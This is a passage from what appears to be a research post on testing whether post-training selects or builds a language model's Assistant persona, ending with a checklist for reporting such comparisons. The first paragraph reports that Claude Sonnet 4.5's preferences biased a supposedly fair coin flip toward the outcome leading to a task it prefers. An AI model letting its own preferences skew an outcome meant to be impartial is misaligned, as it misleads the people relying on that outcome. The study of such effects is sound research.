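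The plateau is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Marks and colleagues report that traits of the Assistant can leak into text it isn't supposed to be writing. They set up a coin flip in the user's turn, with heads leading to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and tails to one it dislikes. In one example, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base version typically gave about even odds across 50 such prompts. If the Assistant's preferences affect every character in this way, a persona could level off lower after post-training even if selection is broadly right.

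The test in the last row of the table is the most promising because it runs in the opposite direction. The researcher gives the base checkpoint the post-trained checkpoint's answers to a few hundred questions about character as demonstrations, then checks whether the base checkpoint gives the Assistant's answers on topics the demonstrations didn't cover. The questions have to avoid skills such as the syntax for calling tools, since Marks and colleagues accept that post-training teaches those. A gap between the two checkpoints on questions of character alone would be hard to explain by selection, provided that adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't close it.

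Another commenter on the post complains that the selection view could also have explained the opposite of several of the results cited in its favour. The authors dispute this, but a researcher can easily avoid the problem here by ranking the panel by similarity to the Assistant and publishing the predicted order of the changes before measuring the curves.

### What to report

Anyone publishing a comparison of this kind should give at least the following:

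- The exact checkpoints, their sizes and numerical precision, the training stages between them, and any instruction data in the base checkpoint's training.
- How the personas were chosen, with results for the whole panel, including personas whose curves never rose.
- The number of questionnaire items, the balance of "Yes" and "No", and separate curves for each.
- The speaker labels or chat template, the tokens per demonstration, the number of shuffles, and the rule for cutting off the end of the curve.
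- The raw probability of the persona's answer and its share of the two permitted answers, with refusals and incoherent replies counted separately.
- For reasoning checkpoints, the number of chains, how the probabilities were averaged, the length of the reasoning, and results with the reasoning switched off.
- The measured log-odds at fixed numbers of demonstrations, such as 0, 4, 16 and 64, with errors taken across shuffles.
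- The fitted formula, all its parameters with joint intervals, the fitting error for each checkpoint, and the result from at least one other formula.
- The crossover for each persona, or "more than" the longest prompt tested, and the share of the panel within reach at each length.
- The same curves for at least two control tasks, and the persona results both with and without the correction.
- The results of a recognition test and a transfer test, so that readers can judge whether the curve describes a character at all.
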